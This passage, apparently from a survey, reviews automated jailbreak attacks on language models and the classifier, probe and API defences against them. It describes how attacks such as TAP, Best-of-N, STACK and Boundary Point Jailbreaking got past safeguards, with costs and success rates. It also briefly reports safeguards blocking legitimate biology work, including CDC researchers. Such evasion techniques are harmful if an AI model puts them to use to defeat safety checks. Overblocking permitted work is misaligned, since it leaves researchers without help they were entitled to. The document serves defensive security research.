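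PAIR and TAP use the target's answers instead of its scores. In PAIR, described in the previous section, a second language model rewrites the request after each reply. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) limited it to 90 queries per request. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP. At each step, the attacking model writes several versions of the prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that have drifted off topic before they reach the target. The evaluator also rates the target's answers, and the attack continues from the highest-rated ones. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded 84% of the time with an average of 22.5 queries. Without the branching, its success rate fell to 48%. Without the off-topic check, it was 72% and the attack needed more than twice as many queries.

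*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses even less feedback. It sends randomly altered copies of one request until the model gives a harmful answer. A refusal does not influence the next attempt, so the method is closer to repeated guessing than to a query-based attack in the strict sense, although it needs the same access.

| Attack | Feedback used | Queries per request | Success rate |
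|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Log-probabilities | Up to 25,000 | 84% and 74% on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Random search (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Log-probabilities | Up to 10,000 search steps, with up to 10 restarts | 96% on GPT-4 Turbo, 100% on GPT-4o |
| PAIR | Text of the answers | Up to 90 | 51% on GPT-3.5, 48% on GPT-4, 73% on Gemini Pro, 0% on Claude 2.1 |
| TAP | Text of the answers | Average of 16 to 29 on GPT-4 models, 116 on Claude 3 Opus | 84% to 94% on GPT-4 models, 60% on Claude 3 Opus |
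| Best-of-N | Text, only to recognise a success | Up to 10,000 | 89% on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

All five attacks try to elicit harmful behaviours. Their success rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different requests, model versions and ways of recognising a success. For PAIR, Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge because it rarely mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one, but in a check against human labels it missed 47% of the successful attacks. When Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR on another version of GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge, they measured a success rate of 60%, compared with the 48% Chao and colleagues reported.

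The number of queries is also a poor guide to an attack's cost. On the newer of the two GPT-3.5 versions, TAP averaged 29 queries per success and PAL averaged 6,100, but Sitawarin and colleagues estimated that TAP cost $1.68 per success and PAL $0.88. Most of TAP's cost came from the model that judges the answers, while PAL's queries were short and mostly requested a single token. However, a provider would find 29 fluent questions much harder to notice than several thousand near-identical ones.

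Mehrotra and colleagues also ran TAP against models with Llama Guard checking their answers, a setup closer to a commercial system than a classifier on its own. The attacker needed no scores from the classifier. Adding Llama Guard lowered the success rate from 90% to 84% on GPT-4 and from 60% to 44% on Claude 3 Opus. On GPT-4o the success rate stayed about the same, at 96%, but the average number of queries rose from 16 to 50.

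### How much of the success comes from learning

Learning from the target's replies seems to explain only a small part of PAIR's success. *LIAR* (2024) breaks down PAIR's results on GPT-3.5 and attributes most of the successes to the first prompts the attacking model wrote, before it had seen any reply. Chao and colleagues had likewise found that many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones. TAP does better than PAIR partly because it selects among its attempts and partly because those attempts are more varied.

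Best-of-N involves almost no learning, yet 100 attempts per request gave a 50% success rate on GPT-4o at a cost of $9. Depending on the model, sending 500 altered copies of a request succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as sending the plain request 500 times. The prompts that worked were not reliable jailbreaks, producing a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again.

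The simple formula for independent attempts would predict faster progress than they observed. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 attempts succeeded on 41% of requests. If every request had been equally hard, 1,000 attempts would have succeeded on more than 99% of them. In fact, even 10,000 attempts succeeded on only 78%. Some requests gave way almost immediately and others hardly ever did. Hughes and colleagues fitted the attack success rate (ASR) after *N* attempts with a power law,

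−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. On the Claude figures, making ten times as many attempts divides the left-hand side by about 1.9, so each further gain costs far more than the last. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, and argues that an apparent change to faster growth at large *N* comes from the limited size of the test sets. This dispute affects predictions beyond 10,000 attempts, but not the measured rates. Best-of-N's altered prompts look odd, and according to *LIAR*, a perplexity filter could easily stop them. Hughes and colleagues turned off the optional safety filter in Google's API, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same.

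### Whether breaking transfer is enough

Hayase and colleagues concluded that defences that rely only on stopping attacks from transferring between models would not be effective. They didn't build and attack such a defence, so the conclusion needs support from other experiments.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested GCG strings that had worked on Vicuna against GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. None of the 50 strings worked on any of the three models, possibly because OpenAI had updated its models against GCG. TAP, which queried the same models directly, succeeded on 90%, 84% and 94% of requests. The two attacks differ in method as well as access, so this comparison may exaggerate the value of queries. In a fairer comparison, TAP prompts that had worked on Vicuna transferred to the three models in 14%, 33% and 41% of cases, still far below TAP's success rates when it could query them.

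R2D2, an open model trained to resist GCG, is a more direct test of a defence built around one known attack. GCG succeeded against it only 6% of the time. The standard attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues did little better, at 12%, despite searching with the model's log-probabilities. They then guessed that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts laid out as a request followed by a suffix. A prompt with a different layout succeeded 90% of the time without the search and 100% with it.

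Query access doesn't guarantee success either. PAIR and TAP each had only 4% success against Llama 2, but PAL then reached 48% and the random search reached 100%, so someone who had tested only the first two attacks might have called the model secure. PAIR never succeeded against Claude 2.1, and suffixes prepared on GPT-4 also failed. Andriushchenko and colleagues report 100% success against Claude 2.1, with up to 100 tries per request, by using a feature of Anthropic's API that let customers write the opening of the model's answer. However, their automated judge made several false positives on this model.

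The conclusion holds up well for defences that do nothing except break transfer, although they still stop people who only copy published strings.

### OpenAI withdraws some scores

GCQ, PAL and the random search all need log-probabilities, so a provider might try to stop them by withholding these scores. OpenAI restricted access to them twice, although the better-documented change doesn't seem to have been made to stop jailbreaks.

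Until about September 2023, OpenAI's text-completion API could return log-probabilities for both the text a customer sent and the text the model wrote. An attacker could therefore get the log-probabilities for a whole target string in one query. OpenAI then removed them for the customer's text but kept them for the model's output. Willison (2023) noted that month in *LLM 0.11* that each token from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct came with up to five alternatives and their log-probabilities.

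A string the model would normally refuse to write is unlikely to appear among those five alternatives. But the API also had a logit bias setting, which made chosen tokens more or less likely. Researchers found they could combine it with the top-five scores to work out the score of almost any token, one token at a time. By Hayase and colleagues' formula, scoring a 20-token target after a 20-token attack text this way uses about 610 billed tokens, compared with 40 before. They used this workaround in their GPT-3.5 test, so the $80 total includes the extra cost of the first restriction. Abandoning unpromising candidates early saved them about 30%.

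In December 2023, however, OpenAI began returning log-probabilities from its chat models. The second restriction came in March 2024, when logit bias stopped changing the scores that the API returned, though it still changed what the model wrote. Callers could therefore no longer use it to recover hidden scores. A developer in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dates the change to 3 March. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a customer reports that by 4 March the API could return the top 20 scores instead of the top five.

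The March change was probably meant to prevent model theft. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) had shown that an ordinary customer could recover part of a commercial model through its API. A language model's last layer expands a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With enough complete sets of scores, an attacker can work out the length of the internal list and then reconstruct the layer, up to some unavoidable ambiguity. The researchers extracted the whole layer from two of OpenAI's older models for less than $20, and estimated that extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

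### What the restrictions cost attackers

Researchers disagree about how much the March change weakened jailbreak attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote that it had made PAL and GCQ ineffective. Hayase and colleagues wrote that attackers could still infer the hidden scores in May 2024 by a slower and significantly more expensive method. The second account is more specific and seems more reliable, but neither group measured the new cost. Since GCQ had mostly cost cents per string, an attacker with a valuable target could have afforded a large increase.

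The restriction also had little effect on the random search, which tracks a single agreeable first word. Andriushchenko and colleagues could usually get that word into the top 20 by adjusting the prompt. Their 100% result on GPT-4o is for a version released in May 2024, two months after the change.

A provider could also add noise to its scores instead of withholding them. OpenAI's scores were already slightly noisy, but the noise gave little protection. Hayase and colleagues scored the same prompt and target 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068. The best and worst candidates that their search kept in reserve usually differed by at least 3 on the same scale, so one reading was normally enough to tell them apart. Andriushchenko and colleagues had more trouble with the variation on GPT-4 Turbo, but their search still succeeded on 96% of requests.

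Returning no scores at all is a stronger measure, but it gives only partial protection. Anthropic's API gave no log-probabilities, so attackers could not run the random search directly on Claude. But suffixes prepared on GPT-4 transferred to Claude 3 Sonnet 100% of the time and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96% of the time, so an attacker could use scores from one company's API to attack another company's model. Best-of-N reached 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without any scores. Sitawarin and colleagues had already described removing log-probabilities and logit bias as a simple defence against attacks like theirs, but one that would make the API considerably less useful and would not stop PAIR or TAP. In February 2026, Boundary Point Jailbreaking required only information about whether a classifier had blocked each query.

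Withholding scores probably protects best against attackers who want the model to output an exact string. PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N succeed with any harmful answer, and none of the tests in the table measured how often they could produce a chosen text word for word. Hayase and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, which is effective at getting general compliance, to that task. It produced at most 1 of the 574 strings, even with access to scores. They left string attacks without log-probabilities for future work. Withholding scores could be worthwhile for a model that can run commands or make payments, even if it does little to prevent ordinary jailbreaks.

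### What they cost everyone else

Developers had used the same scores for ordinary work. In *Is `logprobs` being deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one describes generating several answers and ranking them by their probability under the model. The developer who dated the March change had been using logit bias to limit the top scores to a few chosen tokens, which made it easy to compare the model's probabilities for a fixed set of options. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, others are still looking for a way to do this.

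Some customers considered leaving. One developer in the forum thread *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints* relied on scores for prompt text in a core product and warned that losing them would speed up a planned move to open models. A few forum posts can't show how many customers the changes affected, but they show that the restrictions removed features people were paying for. The restrictions also inconvenienced attackers, but those attackers had other methods available.

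Providers have always differed in which scores they return. Early in 2024, according to Sitawarin and colleagues, OpenAI's chat API returned the top five log-probabilities, one of Cohere's APIs returned all of them, and Anthropic's API and Google's Gemini API returned none. Google's older PaLM 2 API still returned scores for prompt text. This list predates OpenAI's March change and doesn't show what the APIs return in late 2026. OpenAI's *using logprobs* guide explains how to request log-probabilities for output tokens, and its help page on logit bias describes that setting as available on supported chat models. Neither page specifies which of OpenAI's newest models return scores, and the help page doesn't cover whether logit bias affects the returned scores.

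An attacker can also tune a suffix using scores from a public safety classifier, such as OpenAI's moderation tool. If the classifier that guards the provider's own models behaves differently, the attack works only if the suffix transfers to that classifier.

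## 2025 to 2026: classifiers trained to withstand persistent attackers

Most of the 2023 filters looked for signs of tampering, such as improbable text. By 2025, some developers were training classifiers to recognise the harmful content itself, however an attacker had worded it. The best documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, built to stop universal jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a novice trying to make such a weapon would need accurate, detailed answers to many questions. An attack that works on one question is therefore much less dangerous than one that works on nearly all of them.

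### From a written constitution to two classifiers

The constitution is a list, in ordinary language, of what the system should allow and what it should block. For chemical weapons, the harmless side includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the harmful side includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns this list into training data in several steps:

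1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then answers them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Automatic rewriting adds variety through translation, paraphrase and the styles of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
5. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests written by contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what to leave alone.

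When a new kind of attack or harm appears, the company can edit the list and generate new data.

Both classifiers are fine-tuned language models. The input classifier learns to block harmful requests and prompts that try to set up a code that would make the answer impossible to understand without the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer and produces a score after each token. Training compares each score with the label for the complete answer, so the classifier learns to predict from an opening whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

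### Automated tests

To make a version cheap enough to deploy, Anthropic built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too few to distinguish from chance. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions. A version covering all four kinds of weapon wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic.

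All of the test prompts were written in advance, including some designed to get around classifiers. The 4.4% attack success rate therefore doesn't measure what someone could achieve by revising a prompt after each refusal.

### The bounty programme and the public challenge

Anthropic tested that second case with people. It first invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a bug bounty company, to attack a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 were active, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They could read the model's answers, and Anthropic told them which of their submitted answers contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of their reports reached that level on all ten target questions. By the stricter standard of full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six.

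However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so we can infer little from the result about a system that customers would accept. Through the programme, Anthropic also found a fault outside the classifiers that, for a time, let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Until Anthropic found this fault, one report looked like a universal jailbreak.

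Sharma and colleagues roughly estimate the protection from the best participant's result, assuming that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a dangerous process. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, which they would not be with a universal jailbreak, since the same attack would work on nearly every step.

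In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version of its classifier system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline, and paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

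Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have retrained them and investigated accounts that kept triggering them. But a real attacker has more than a week and can share a working jailbreak with others. Participants found one universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats, so the classifiers probably made manual query-based attacks very laborious, but not impossible.

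### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing revealed two weaknesses, both caused by each classifier seeing only half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the input classifier could miss a harmful request scattered through a long harmless text, and the output classifier could miss an answer in disguised language that made sense only next to the prompt. These attacks also reduced the model's performance. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

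The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers, so the next design used it less often. A smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the exchange classifier. The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a probe.

A probe takes the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing each token, and combines them into a single score:

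p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b).

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the score over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged.

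In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then blocks based on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The probe and classifier work well together partly because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Real traffic refused |
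|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then stronger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last refusal rate comes from real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over the month ending on 1 January 2026. Some of that traffic may have been harmful, so wrongly blocked harmless queries made up at most 0.05% of it.

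The reductions in compute are large and convincing, but the gains in robustness rest on small numbers. Testers found two high-risk jailbreaks in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, compared with about four expected at the first system's rate. That difference could easily be luck, and so could the final system's single jailbreak. The three newer systems together had 8 in about 993,000 queries, when the old rate would have produced 18 or 19. This is better evidence of an improvement, although Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first looks, because Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, while their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

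Screening in two stages has a built-in weakness, because a harmful exchange that the first stage passes never reaches the second. If the first stage misses a share *m₁* of attacks and the second misses a share *m₂* of those it receives, the whole system misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁) · m₂.

With *m₁* at 1% and *m₂* at 4%, the combined miss rate is about 5%, and no improvement to the second classifier can bring it below 1%. This is why the probe has to escalate 5.5% of traffic, even though the system refuses only about a hundredth of the escalated traffic.

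No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Bounty participants didn't find one for the two-stage version without a probe either, but expert testers outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Automation matters because Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, defeated classifiers that had resisted human testers, as Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) recount in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*.

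### Google's probes for Gemini

Google reached a similar design for a different problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes that read only the user's input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyber misuse is hard to screen for because attackers and defenders ask very similar questions.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks embedded in very long ones, since a short harmful passage barely moves the average. One version that used only the highest-scoring individual tokens caught all of these attacks, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, because more tokens give a probe more chances to make a mistake. For further tests, Google's researchers chose a version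 that takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest one.

They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests blocked** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
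| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short plain requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that build up over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests reworded by a language model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. The researchers also tested combinations in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash. One combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

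The probe missed known jailbreaks less often than plain harmful requests. These jailbreaks were public techniques, including GCG-style suffixes, so they may have made harmful requests easier to spot. Fluent rewording made the requests harder to spot and got past the probe more than 40% of the time. Kramár and colleagues call this last test "adaptive red teaming", but the final version rewrote each request once, without feedback from the classifier. An attacker who could learn from refusals would presumably do better, and the researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

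Google has used these findings in probes that it runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. It is less clear how far such probes extend to other harms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), published in November, still lists biological weapons and transfer to other deployed systems as open problems.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

Most published defences have done far worse against adaptive attacks than their first tests suggested. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested twelve of them in October 2025. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Only two target jailbreaks, while the rest target prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user.

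| Defence | Target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RPO, a protective prompt | Jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, a form of safety training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which emphasise the user's task | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| StruQ, a form of safety training | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign, a form of safety training | Prompt injection | 96% |
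| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, separate classifiers | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard, a separate classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON, which runs the model a second time to compare its actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |
| Data Sentinel, which tests inputs with a secret | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

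The attackers had different kinds of access. One attack on RPO used gradients. The other attack on RPO and the attacks on Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel used a language model that saw the defended system's output and a score for each attempt. This model learned over 32 sessions of five rounds per target. Against the four separate classifiers, an automated search received each classifier's verdict and confidence score. The researchers chose not to limit computing power, so the success rates show that these defences can fail, but not how much computing power an attack would need.

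More than 500 people also took part in a competition against several of the prompt-injection defences. They could see the model's actions and whether their attacks had succeeded, and collectively they beat every scenario. On a subset where the researchers compared human attackers with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69% of cases.

Constitutional Classifiers were not among the twelve defences the study tested. Three of the four separate classifiers it did test were small models that detect planted instructions, which is a different task from recognising chemical-weapons content. Anthropic's API also doesn't return a classifier's confidence score. The study's 90% figure therefore can't be used as the success rate against Claude or Gemini, though the study does give good reason to doubt any defence whose developers tested it only with fixed prompts.

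### STACK and layered pipelines

Real products combine several safeguards, so an attack has to get past all of them. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of this kind from open models, with Qwen3-14B answering requests and Google's Gemma 2 checking both the request and the answer. They set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a business could tolerate. The strongest existing attack they tried never succeeded on a set of clearly dangerous requests.

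STACK attacks the components separately and then combines the results. In the main test, the attacker had black-box access and could tell which component had blocked each query, but saw no scores. The best of four versions succeeded on 71% of requests. The search used 507 hours on high-end processors and, judging by its settings, made hundreds of thousands of queries. After the search, each harmful request took up to 40 attempts.

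A transfer version succeeded on 33% of the same requests. The attacker spent 15 processor-hours preparing it on a surrogate pipeline with different classifiers, then needed at most 40 queries to the target per request. It takes fewer resources and is much harder to notice than the query-based version, but is less than half as successful. McKenzie and colleagues chose the best candidates by testing them on the target's individual components, a small advantage that a real attacker might not have.

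Both figures come from attacks on a pipeline that the researchers built themselves. Its output classifier waited for the complete answer, whereas Anthropic's reads the answer as it is generated, and the researchers expect their transfer attack to fail against such a classifier. They also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components one at a time, so the general approach isn't limited to small open models, even if the 71% figure applies only to them.

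The main recommendation is to make all refusals look the same, so that attackers can't tell which component to attack. Providers have a reason not to follow it. Anthropic's customers, for example, use the refusal marker to decide when to switch to another model.

### Claude Fable 5 and the move to weaker models

In June 2026, Anthropic built this kind of substitution into a product. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two configurations of the same model. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for general use and has added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and frontier AI development. When one of these classifiers triggers, a weaker model from the Opus family handles the request instead.

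At launch, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored about the same as that model on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers caught the tasks. An attacker who fails to get past the classifiers can still use a capable model, so the classifiers only deny attackers the extra ability that Fable 5 has over Opus 4.8. Harmless users who trigger the classifiers by mistake lose less than they would with a refusal, so Anthropic can have the classifiers cover a broader range of requests.

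Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards stricter at launch than it considered ideal, according to an archived copy of the launch announcement. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company initially blocked almost all biology questions, then rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August update reduced biology fallbacks to Claude Opus 5 by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually reach Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional drug development.

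Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, which means up to 5% had at least one. The narrower weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of traffic. The two rates aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests, but the wider boundary clearly affects more people. It probably also makes attacks harder, because disguising a dangerous biology question as ordinary research no longer helps if the classifier blocks ordinary research too.

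SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty for breaking Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards attracted about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked on specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. The system card concludes that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

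The public bounty is only weak evidence for that conclusion. If universal jailbreaks turned up once in every 300,000 attempts, as in the 2025 challenge, a run of 100,000 would still contain none about 70% of the time. Soon after launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Part of the difficulty is agreeing on what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are and aren't meant to stop, and a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, keeps the additional biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

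### Cisco's test of biological-weapon questions

An outside test in July 2026 had less favourable results. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The researchers needed only ordinary access and the text of the answers, and their attack success rate reached 88%.

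This result and Anthropic's probably measure different things, since they are otherwise hard to reconcile. Information about biological weapons is a broad category that includes some textbook material. Anthropic's bounties counted a jailbreak as universal only if one method drew detailed answers to a whole set of questions. The 88% is also the highest rate, so it doesn't show how often attacks on a typical model succeeded. Still, a novice can learn something dangerous without a universal jailbreak, and the limit of five turns allowed far fewer queries than the hundreds of thousands in the other tests.

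The same article describes the opposite failure. During a hantavirus outbreak, Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

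## February 2026: an automated attack that sees only whether a query was blocked

By late 2025, an attacker facing Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers usually learned only whether the classifier had blocked a query. On 17 February 2026, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated attack that needs only that information. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that BPJ found universal jailbreaks against the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier guarding GPT-5.

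When an attacker sees only whether a query was blocked, the hard part is telling whether a change has helped, because a strong classifier blocks every early version of an attack. BPJ gradually revises text placed before a harmful question and tests each revision on easier cases, where small improvements can change the classifier's verdict. AISI withheld parts of the algorithm, its code, and the text that worked on the commercial systems.

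The researchers first tried BPJ on a simple classifier they made by instructing GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to block harmful requests. Each of three runs succeeded after 25,000 to 30,000 queries. Random text never got past this classifier, so BPJ's success came from learning, not just from the number of attempts. BPJ needed more than 20 times as many queries against the commercial classifiers, which is some evidence that better classifiers slow the search.

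### Costs and scores

AISI attacked the GPT-5 classifier as it stood on 6 and 7 November 2025, and the Sonnet 4.5 classifier as it stood on 27 November. It chose Sonnet 4.5 over the larger Opus 4.5 because Constitutional Classifiers guarded both models and Sonnet was faster and cheaper to query.

The test questions all concerned biological misuse and called for long, detailed answers. Anthropic supplied the questions for Claude, and AISI wrote a different set for GPT-5 that clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Each question has a rubric for checking whether the answer contains specific technical details. The score measures how much of this detail an answer contains, so it isn't an attack success rate. An average of 25% could come from many partial answers or a few complete ones.

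| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with basic follow-up prompting | 68% | – |
| Best score with basic follow-up prompting | 80.4% | – |

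The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, and they fall when Davies and colleagues count every attempt. Some attempts failed because the classifier still blocked them, and others because the main model refused. The 75.6% for GPT-5 is therefore the average quality of only the answers the attacker received. On Claude, simple measures such as asking again raised the average from 25.5% to 68%, which suggests that much of the missing detail was due to how the model answered rather than to the classifier.

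Queries cost about 50 cents per 1,000 for Claude and 26 cents for GPT-5. A tenfold price increase would have raised the cost of the Claude search to $3,300, far less than the $55,000 Anthropic paid out in its 2025 challenge. The attacker also needed little information. Each query returned at most one bit of feedback, so the whole Claude search used at most 660,000 bits, or about 80 kilobytes.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced the attack before AISI published it. According to AISI, Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated black-box attack it knew of to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human-written attacks.

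These results also weaken the case for judging a classifier by how long it withstands human testers. The 2026 conference abstract of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* describes expert and automated testing as the de facto measure of how well a safeguard works. Anthropic's 2025 challenge, which produced one fully universal jailbreak, was a poor guide to what an automated attack could do with twice as many queries, though it was a fair measure of what people could do by hand in a week.

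### One search, many questions

An attacker does not have to repeat the search for each new question. In the test with the simple classifier, Davies and colleagues developed an attack on one question from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and tested it on the whole collection. As the search went on, the attack worked on more of the other questions, including some on unrelated topics. The improvement wasn't always steady, and some starting questions produced more widely useful attacks than others. The scores for Claude and GPT-5 also come from questions that the search had not used.

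The researchers don't know why an attack developed on one question works so well on others, and list this as an open problem. This transfer makes the attack much cheaper to use. Spread over 100 questions, the $330 search costs $3.30 per question, plus a few queries to get each answer. Until the provider changes the classifier, anyone who obtains the finished text can also replay it without any search, as people did with the GCG suffixes in 2023.

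Like those suffixes, the published example of BPJ's output, from the test on the simple classifier, is a jumble of word fragments and pieces of code. A perplexity filter would probably have flagged it, though Davies and colleagues don't report testing one. An attacker searching against a system with such a filter would also learn from the filter's blocks. But Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that it was difficult to make attack text both fluent and effective, so a filter that takes little compute might still increase the number of queries needed.

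### Bans, people and development time

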